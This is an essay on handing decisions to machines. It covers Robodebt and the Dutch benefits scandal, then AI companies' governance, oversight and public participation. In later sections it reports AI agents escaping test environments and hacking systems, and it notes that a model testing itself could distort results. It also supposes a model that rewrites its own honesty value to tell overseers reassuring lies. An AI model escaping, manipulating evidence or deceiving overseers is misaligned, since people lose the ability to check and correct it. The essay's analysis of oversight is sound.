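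By the end of 2016, the public was complaining too, and the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog for government agencies, opened an investigation. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Although the Ombudsman's office was independent of the department, it repeated the department's error because it relied on the department for information.

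Meanwhile, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against the scheme five times from March 2017. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so his rulings settled individual cases but the scheme continued. The New Daily reported in *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews later admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice also found that averaging was not permitted, but The Canberra Times reports that nobody finalised it or acted on it.

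The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke the law. The Federal Court also ruled against the scheme that year. By then, almost five years had passed since the warnings of early 2015, and more than two and a half since Carney's first ruling. The government had wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

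Compensating victims took even longer. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026, bringing the cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had already recommended that tribunals publish important welfare decisions and that officials be legally required to help the Ombudsman.

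### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the model took nationality into account. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance, so a family a few hundred euros short might owe tens of thousands.

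In 2014 the tax office stopped the allowances of hundreds of families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, realised that many had done nothing wrong, but the office delayed its answers and withheld documents. The national ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of the families and recommended in August 2017 that the office compensate them. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office, had given similar advice that March. Her superiors did not follow it, and parliament learned of her memo only in 2020.

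Parents could go to court, but this rarely helped. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required the tax office to reclaim everything, and lower courts mostly followed it. A parent who appealed might see several judges who were independent of the tax office but not of each other, like the five reviewers with the same manual. In October 2019 the Council changed its reading of the law, although parliament had not amended it. Journalists and two members of parliament had spent the previous years exposing the cases. The government resigned in January 2021, and compensating the parents took years longer.

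### What did the machines cause?

Robodebt's software calculated correctly. Officials chose the averaging method and concealed the doubts about it, so a more accurate computer would not have helped unless somebody had let it use a different method. Automation increased the scale of the scheme. The government planned to apply the process to some 867,000 cases, according to an extract from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. If officials had been required to read each file before sending a demand, many would have seen that a person had worked for only part of the year. The law supported the recipients, and the scheme ended when the government had to follow it.

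In the Netherlands, the law, at least as the Council of State interpreted it, was a large part of the problem. The model influenced which families came under suspicion, and its use of nationality was discriminatory. But it did not set the all-or-nothing rule, and a fraud team, not the model, pursued the families in Eindhoven. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the same harsh treatment more evenly.

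Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on governments to ban risk profiling in social security altogether, arguing that technical fixes cannot remove its biases and that secrecy prevents people from challenging it. A ban would have stopped the Dutch model from singling out foreigners, but the tax office could still have failed to answer the parents' lawyer. Robodebt's averaging could also have gone ahead, because it didn't depend on predicting anyone's risk.

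In both countries, people found the error years before it ended, so the main failure was in correcting it. Those who noticed it could not make the government act, and those who could have acted did not know, did not want to know, or believed that the law prevented them from acting. Automation made this failure more harmful because the system could repeat the error thousands of times while people argued about it.

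### Can people who stop deciding still review?

Carney could recognise Robodebt's mistake because he knew welfare law and had spent years deciding such cases. If machines take over a kind of decision for long enough, there may be fewer people like him. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), automation leaves people to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which takes the most skill, but deprives them of the routine practice that would maintain that skill.

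Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop is worrying, but the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop.

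Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where they were and noticing that an instrument had failed. Reviewers' work consists almost entirely of such tasks, so their skills may be especially likely to fade.

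Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than those who worked alone, but did 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the loss depends on how people use the machine.

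All three studies measured how well people do a task themselves, and reviewing one may require less skill. A clerk who cannot write a legal opinion can still check whether a quotation is real. But to notice that an opinion overlooks the best argument, she would need to know what a good opinion contains.

Shi and colleagues come closer to measuring review. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups of people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% when a version of the model suggested possible answers. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the difference. Even if it did, this would suggest that people followed bad suggestions, and they might do as well as before once the suggestions stopped. There is still little evidence about whether judges or officials who rely on a machine for years get worse at noticing its mistakes.

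The danger is probably greatest when staff change. The benefits officer who spent her first month phoning claimants could start phoning them again, and might need only a few weeks to get back into practice. A colleague who joined after everyone had begun to follow the scores would never have phoned a claimant, and might not know that employers sometimes pay two months' wages at once.

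## Which decisions about AI are being handed over now?

AI companies probably use AI more heavily than any court or benefits office, and they use it to oversee models as well as build them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it has formally handed a major oversight decision to a machine. People still set the limits and approve each release. But AI systems produce a growing share of the evidence they rely on, so these people could end up delegating their decisions as gradually as the benefits officer did.

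### Six decisions

Somebody has to decide what values to train a model on, what level of risk is acceptable, whether the evidence of safety is good enough, whether to release the model, how much it may do unsupervised, and when to withdraw it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make several of these decisions. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, staff write a risk report every three to six months. They describe what the company's models can do, what might go wrong, what protections exist, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report goes to Amodei and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy next.

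They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the Trust have to approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with competitors, such as the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because other companies already sell similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can use a risk report to signal that the whole industry's risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Similarly, under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group gave advice and company leaders decided.

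Anthropic's staff also write Claude's constitution, a public document about the values and character they want Claude to have. In the acknowledgements of the January 2026 version, Anthropic credits Claude models with commenting on drafts and writing first drafts of some passages. People settled the final wording, so Claude only assisted, but the assistance was unusual because Claude was helping to write the values on which Anthropic would train it.

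The policy is less specific about how long an AI system may work before a person looks at what it did. A risk report must at least cover any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. Amodei said limits might be needed on Claude's work on its own successors. According to a Chinese trade-press report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic has told investors that it is considering a policy change to keep people in control of this work.

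| Decision | Who makes it at Anthropic | What AI systems do |
|---|---|---|
| What values to train on | Staff who write the constitution | Comment on drafts; grade answers in training |
| What level of risk is acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No formal role |
| Whether the evidence of safety suffices | The same two people | Help to run tests and analyse results |
| Whether to release a model | The same two people | No formal role |
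| How much a model may do unsupervised | Nobody in particular, under the policy | Monitor other AI systems at work |
| When to withdraw a model | Presumably the same two people, unless a government orders it | Flag dangerous uses |

### Where AI systems do the checking

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Training then makes such answers more likely. Nobody could read all these comparisons, so the company delegates most of them to the model. This is a little like letting a computer apply the tax rate that parliament chose, but applying "be honest" to a conversation takes more judgment than multiplying an income by 20%.

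Models also help to test other models, and sometimes themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic disclosed there that staff under time pressure had used the model to fix the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a model with bad aims could distort the measurements this way.

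Anthropic and OpenAI have internal systems for monitoring their AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has looked for ways to defeat these systems. Anthropic plans to go further, to what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from its constitution for Claude.

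Without AI, most of those logs would go unread. But if AI reads them, it will determine which entries people see, and if it shares the blind spots of the systems it watches, people may never look at the evidence they need. Anthropic warns of a related danger in its policy, saying that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. This warning is among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

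Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't repeat the tests, but they are still making the decision if a test result, or an objection from an engineer who ran the test, could change their minds. The policy gives such objections a chance to reach them. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the two decision-makers receive internal criticism along with the report. Outsiders have little way of knowing how often any of this changes a decision.

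### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company treats this threshold as serious because faster research could make every other danger from AI develop faster.

A company can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which Anthropic relied on, is to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

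Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose Anthropic normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, which together increase its effective computing power ninefold. At double the rate, its effective computing power would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of AI capabilities (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.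 METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

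*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra disagreed about the situation in November, concluding from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the confidential evidence.

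Four days later Anthropic announced that it had. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading.

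More data could narrow the estimate of how fast the models are improving, but Anthropic would still have to decide how far to act on a forecast. It may spend money on precautions it does not need yet if it declares the threshold met too early, but if it waits for benchmark scores, it will learn about an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admits it has noticed an acceleration too late before, so it had good reason to rely on a forecast. But benchmarks can't measure which mistake would be worse, and how long Anthropic should wait depends on the answer.

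Relying on expectation also makes the announcement harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. Anthropic's agreement with METR let the company remove non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal, and added that much of the missing evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Even the people who saw everything therefore had to use their judgment, and the public can't assess how well they did so.

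METR's work still makes errors easier to correct. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. Like the Ombudsman who cleared Robodebt, METR depends on the organisation it examines for information, but it could study internal data and interview staff about the data. Anthropic also gave METR free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse data, so AI was assisting with the outside check too.

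In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but urges Congress to demand the full report. Elected representatives would have a stronger claim than METR to weigh the risks on the public's behalf, but they would probably need METR's help to understand the evidence.

The announcement obliges Anthropic to do less than one might expect. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, which it had already launched by April. The company doesn't firmly promise to meet the stricter standards it recommends for the industry. It must get outside review of a risk report if the Trust requests it, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The announcement was about future models, so it doesn't clearly require a review by itself. Anthropic told investors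 it was still evaluating the implications.

### Could one number set the limit?

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November would let a company go past each agreed limit on its AI's abilities only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin, who reported the proposal, wrote that it used perplexity, a measure suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

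Before each word in a passage, the model gives every possible next word a probability. If the *N* words that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

Suppose a model gave the four words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 gives 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

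This measure is attractive partly because it tends to fall smoothly as companies use more computing power and data, so they could see a limit coming. Jared Kaplan, who helped to establish this pattern in 2020 before co-founding Anthropic, is the proposal's most prominent critic. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

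A company near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and spend the computing power on reinforcement learning instead. The model might become a much better programmer or hacker while its perplexity stayed the same. Companies could also cheat easily, because they would benefit from looking weaker under a limit, and it isn't hard to make a model slightly worse at predicting a particular set of texts. Perplexity also depends on which texts the companies choose and how each model divides words into pieces, so they would have to agree on both.

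These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. A broader index might be harder to game, although METR's results for Anthropic varied widely even with one. Kaplan's objections do not show that limits are a bad idea, and his offer to collaborate suggests he doesn't think they are.

Even a perfect measure could not determine how far AI should exceed human ability or which safeguards are adequate. Those decisions depend on how much risk people should bear, and for what benefit. Altman and Pachocki seem to agree that people should make them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, they wrote that a "key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing". OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow AI development. But under Altman and Brockman's proposal, companies would agree on the limits, and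 most people do not work for those companies.

### Who takes part?

Some readers of Arendt find action wherever colleagues meet as equals, and they could find some of it inside an AI company. An engineer who tells a meeting that a model is not ready, and persuades others to delay its release, begins something that nobody could have predicted. But the engineer and the chief executive are not equals when they disagree about the release, and the people the model will affect are not in the meeting.

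Employees can try to imagine how a release would look to those people. A researcher in San Francisco might consider a schoolteacher in Lagos whose pupils use Claude for homework, but he may not know that the pupils share one phone, just as the councillor did not know when the last bus left. Many employees also own shares in the company or hope to, which gives them a common interest that the teacher does not have.

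Anthropic's trustees are supposed to counterbalance such interests. According to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed for the company's planned stock-market listing, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to ordinary shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust may improve the company's decisions, and its independence from profit is valuable, but the public did not choose the trustees and cannot dismiss them.

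Anthropic can also change its safety policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the whole arrangement depends on trusting Anthropic.

Companies make many decisions that affect strangers, and people don't expect to vote on the design of a new car, but governments set the safety standards the car has to meet. Anthropic accepts much of this argument and writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

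### Asking the public

Anthropic has tried giving the public a part in choosing a model's values. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants voted on short statements in an online tool called Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues (2024) selected statements that had support across groups of participants with different opinions, removed duplicates, and rewrote the rest as a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. They report that a model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on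 the company's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

This suggests that the public can help write a model's values without making the model less useful. But the project had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank chatbot answers, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes suggested by their rankings and rejected others.

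Mushkani (2026) argues in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that such projects can collect many opinions without giving participants authority. Participants in the Anthropic project could vote, but the researchers chose how to combine the votes, and the company decided what to do with the result. Mushkani distinguishes supplying data to a system from being able to contest, revise or appeal the decisions behind it.

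One of his examples comes from a project in which 30 community organisations helped train a model that produces pictures of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 ideas about what makes a space inclusive, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of pictures on each criterion, making 37,710 comparisons in all. The researchers turned these comparisons into training data by majority vote.

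People preferred the resulting model's pictures to the original model's more often than not. But participants had often declined to choose between two pictures, and a training method that requires a choice can't use that response. Someone comparing two public squares for safety, for example, might have wanted to know how they looked at night, or thought that one was safer for children and the other for women walking alone.

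Arendt's account supports a related criticism, that adding up preferences is not the same as judging together. Participants in Polis never had to explain a vote or answer someone who disagreed. Selecting statements with broad support also leaves out the questions that divide people, such as whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and these are the ones they most need to discuss.

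The criticism is fair, but Polis did more than an ordinary survey. Participants read what strangers had written and could raise concerns the researchers hadn't thought of, which is a first step towards considering a matter from other people's positions. A thousand people could hardly have had a single conversation, but a company could address more of the criticism by letting smaller groups argue about the divisive statements and letting participants object to the final wording before training begins.

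A company could also commit to answering the people it consults. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an index that scores AI developers on public participation, among other things. A consultation earns credit if the company publishes what people proposed, what it accepted or rejected, and why. This would make it easier to notice when a company ignores the public. But a company could earn the credit and still reject every proposal, so the index measures whether it listens and explains itself, not whether the public has any power.

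All these projects concern a model's values or behaviour. None asked participants whether to release a model or what risk of catastrophe would be acceptable. Those questions would be harder to ask because much of the evidence is technical or confidential. But the participants in the Polis project might have had views on whether a company should build a more dangerous model because its competitors were about to.

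### The European Commission's powers

A public authority can now overrule the companies on some of these decisions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

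Commissioners have a better claim than trustees to decide for Europeans, because the elected European Parliament approves the Commission and can dismiss it. This authority is still indirect, and the schoolteacher in Lagos has no part in it. The Commission also needs technical help, which METR and other organisations provide. The same few experts may therefore advise both a company and its regulator, which makes it more important that they are right.

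The companies still make the first decision about risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which each company writes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can then examine whether the company has met its obligations.

Its first major test may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could order a company to withdraw a finished model but would have much less control over what the company lets an unfinished one do.

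## Which judgments should stay with people?

Few laws or company policies specify which decisions an AI system must never make. Anyone who wants to write such a rule could start with five questions, which follow from the earlier arguments about legitimacy and error correction:

1. Are the ends themselves in dispute?
2. Does the decision bind people who are owed an answer from someone answerable?
3. Does it set the terms on which others check the AI system?
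4. Can the people affected undo it?
5. Would an independent check survive if a machine made the decision?

Herzog's questions for sorting decisions overlap with the question about ends, but they mostly concern what algorithms do well. The other four questions would still matter if a machine were good at everything.

### Never, or hardly ever?

When people disagree about ends, such as whether fifty minutes is too long a journey to hospital, there is no agreed result that a machine could be better at reaching. This creates a strong presumption that people should settle such disputes, but the parties can agree to set it aside. For example, two villages that have argued for a year over who pays for the ambulance might both prefer to let a machine pick, much as they might toss a coin.

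Someone is answerable for a decision if she has to explain it and can lose her post over it. An official can often answer for a rule without looking at each case, as with parking fines. The presumption that a person should decide is weak when the rule leaves nothing to decide, and it grows stronger the more the rule leaves open. The only acts people should never delegate are those like apologies, in which someone takes responsibility by performing the act.

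The question about checks supports a wider "never". Suppose a company lets its monitoring system edit the list of actions it reports to people. The system stops reporting deleted files because most of those alarms were false. If one deletion in a thousand hides a break-in, nobody will see it, so nobody will learn that the change was a mistake. A better system would make fewer such mistakes, but people still couldn't tell how good it was. The system can still propose the change for a person to accept or reject. Having a similar model approve it would not help much, because both would probably miss the same things.

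A decision that nobody can undo deserves extra care, but irreversibility alone isn't enough reason never to delegate it. A self-driving car that swerves to avoid a child can't undo the swerve, yet nobody would want it to wait for a person to decide.

If delegating a decision would remove the only independent check, people should keep the decision until there is another check. For example, a hospital that wants software to read its X-rays could have a radiologist read a random tenth of them without seeing the software's results, and delegate the rest.

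In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) would rule out delegation in more cases. They describe a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. In their view, a person has to take part in making these decisions, and reviewing the results afterwards is not enough. They argue that somebody has to bear responsibility for such decisions and that a machine cannot, but they leave open whether machines could decide well.

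They consider the reply that people already take responsibility when they write the rules that the software follows. They answer that nobody can write rules for circumstances that nobody foresaw. This is convincing where the rules run out, but a person is needed there because the case requires judgment. Coercion and irreversibility raise the stakes but don't create the same need for a person. For example, a parking fine is coercive, but a minister can answer for the rule behind it without being present when a computer issues each fine.

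### Can people delegate the choice to delegate?

Somebody has to answer the five questions, and a machine might be better than people at that too. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, argues that an agent must not decide for itself, while it is working, which of its decisions people may delegate. Accountable people should decide this in advance, record their decision and revisit it.

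Others would hand over much more. As Teslo reads him, the blogger Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with human values. They could simply ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

According to one argument, people can keep or lose the power to take back authority they have delegated, but they cannot delegate that power. An AI system has no authority of its own, so it may settle a question only if the people with the right to settle it allow it to. If they have delegated that authority, they can take it back. If they also hand over the decision about whether to take it back, they still have the final say as long as they can reverse this handover. If they can't reverse it, they have given their authority away instead of delegating it.

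Under this argument, people can still delegate some choices about what to delegate. A town council can let its manager decide which jobs to contract out, and the manager can let software decide which letters need a personal reply, because the council can overrule the manager and the manager can switch off the software. Only the final authority, which belongs to whoever has nobody above them, is impossible to delegate.

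One defence of the argument is that the alternative leads to an infinite regress, but this shows only that people must make the first choice, not that they must keep the power to reverse it. If system A gets its authority from system B, and B from C, none of them has any authority unless the chain begins with people. Engin and colleagues similarly say that having AI systems review each other lengthens the chain of authorisation without ending it in a human decision-maker. But one human decision is enough to stop the regress. If citizens voted once to let a machine govern forever, every later decision would trace back to that vote.

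People can give authority away permanently, but this is a surrender and not a delegation. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered the related question of whether a parliament that can pass any law can pass one that later parliaments cannot repeal. He thought both answers were coherent. A parliament might be all-powerful at every moment, so that it can never bind its successors, or it might be able to use its power once to limit itself for good. Parliaments have even abolished themselves. East Germany's voted in August 1990 to join West Germany and ceased to exist, along with the country, that October.

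A better objection to a permanent handover is that the voters would give away something that doesn't belong to them. A girl born a year after the vote would live under the machine without having had a say or any way to dismiss it. Engin and colleagues similarly hold that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents later generations from contesting it. Every generation leaves its successors debts, motorways and borders they did not choose, so the girl's complaint can't simply be that nobody asked her. It is also that she could change nothing, whatever she came to think of the machine, whereas East Germans got votes in the united country and their children can still change its laws.

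People also have a prudential reason to keep the power to dismiss a machine government. Suppose there is a 95% chance that such a government would save 10 lives a year compared with a human one, and a 5% chance that it would cause 100 more deaths a year. Over fifty years, a permanent handover would save 0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 5,000 = 225 lives on average. If people could dismiss a bad machine government and did so after five years, the average would be 0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 500 = 450.

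But people might also dismiss a good machine by mistake. With the same numbers, a permanent handover would save more lives if people were more than about 53% likely to dismiss a good machine after five years. Keeping the power to dismiss it is therefore prudent only if people would use that power reasonably well.

So the rule that people must keep the final say rests mainly on what they owe to those who come after them. It is more than prudence, but it is not a truth of logic. I would say people should never give up the final say, but this is a moral claim, and someone who cares only about results could reject it.

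People can also keep the power formally but lose it in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If a machine government wrote the only reports on its own performance, citizens might vote every four years on whether to dismiss it and never find a reason to. In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws for four years. The time limit made no difference, because by 1937 parliament had no opposition left to vote against an extension.

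### Seven decisions

The table gives my answers to the five questions for seven decisions, and what people should keep in each case.

| Decision | Ends in dispute? | Answer owed? | Sets AI's own checks? | Can be undone? | Independent check survives? | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a tax form | No | Yes, for the rule | No | Yes | Yes | Appeals, and a watch on the overall pattern |
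| Flagging benefit fraud | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly | If people also check unflagged files | The threshold, and any decision to stop payments |
| Setting bail | Yes | Yes | No | Not fully | Yes, in a proper hearing | The decision to detain, for now |
| Granting a pardon | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | Barely | The decision to show mercy |
| Releasing a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Often | Partly | With outside testers | The final decision |
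| Amending a model's values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Probably not | The final decision |
| Emergency shutdown | Rarely | Yes, for the rule | Not if people write the rule | Usually | If the device is separate | The rule and the restart |

Suppose a man enters his salary on a tax form as 45,000 instead of 54,000, and his employer has reported the right figure. Software can correct the form because Parliament has settled how much tax he owes, he can compare the correction with his payslips, and the tax office can refund him if the software is wrong.

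Robodebt also looked like routine arithmetic, but its averaging was in effect a new rule. Small corrections can also add up. If the software wrongly reduced every courier's expenses by €30, hardly anyone would bother to appeal. Engin and colleagues argue that someone must watch for harmful patterns that no single decision would reveal, and have the power to correct them.

Suppose 100 of a benefits agency's 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and its software flags 500 people, including 80 of the 100. Officials will investigate 420 innocent people to catch 80 guilty ones. Whether that is acceptable is a question about ends, so an accountable person should choose the threshold for flagging, and the software can then apply it. An official should also read a claimant's file before stopping payments, because the agency can repay the money later but can't undo an eviction that happens in the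 meantime.

A judge setting bail weighs a possible crime against the defendant's certain loss of freedom. People disagree about how to compare the two, and nobody can give back a week spent in jail. Engin and colleagues include bail among the decisions in which human oversight is increasingly nominal, but American judges have often rejected a machine's advice, so their decisions are not usually a formality.

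These answers support a strong presumption that a judge should decide, but they don't show that the decision should never be delegated. In Kleinberg's simulation, an algorithm could jail up to two-fifths fewer people without increasing crime. If a field trial confirmed this, and legislators had openly chosen how to weigh crime against detention, keeping the decision with judges would mean jailing many people for the sake of a principle. A compromise would be to let the algorithm release people but allow only a judge to detain them. Legislators would still have to answer to the victim of anyone the algorithm released.

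**Granting a pardon.** Pardons exist partly for cases in which a court applied the law correctly and the result still seems too harsh. No rule can fully determine when to grant one, and a machine cannot show mercy on the public's behalf. But no governor can read 20,000 prisoners' files, so a system could help by finding people whose sentences would be much shorter under today's law. If it sends her only fifty files, it has in effect refused the other 19,950 prisoners. She can prevent this by letting prisoners apply to her office directly and having staff read their applications.

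**Releasing a frontier model.** A company's leaders have to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of people who never agreed to it. They can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but not one that the public has downloaded. If a frontier model helps build and monitor its successor, releasing it inside the company also partly determines how well anyone can check later systems. An AI system should never make the final decision on whether to release a frontier model, though software could release a minor update that only corrects a chatbot's spelling of Welsh place names.

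AI systems can do much of the work that leads up to a release. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law, which allows legislators to delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when delegating a major question. Caputo suggests that an AI system with similarly clear guidance could research and propose a risk threshold, which an accountable person could then accept or reject.

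That person may also need time. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had also delayed the start of the next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The same day, according to Constantin, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The companies can evidently still stop, but competition gives them a reason not to.

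**Amending a model's values.** Suppose a model proposes to change "be honest" to "be honest unless a lie would prevent serious harm". Many moral philosophers would agree with the change. But if the model could adopt it alone and the change was a mistake, the company might never find out, because the model might judge that a reassuring lie to the company would prevent harm. Models that grade answers during training would also start to reward such lies. An AI system should therefore never have the final say over its own values or those of its successors. The company can still adopt a good proposal after people have considered it, though this takes some time.

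On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. An automatic limit on losses could have shut the software down much sooner.

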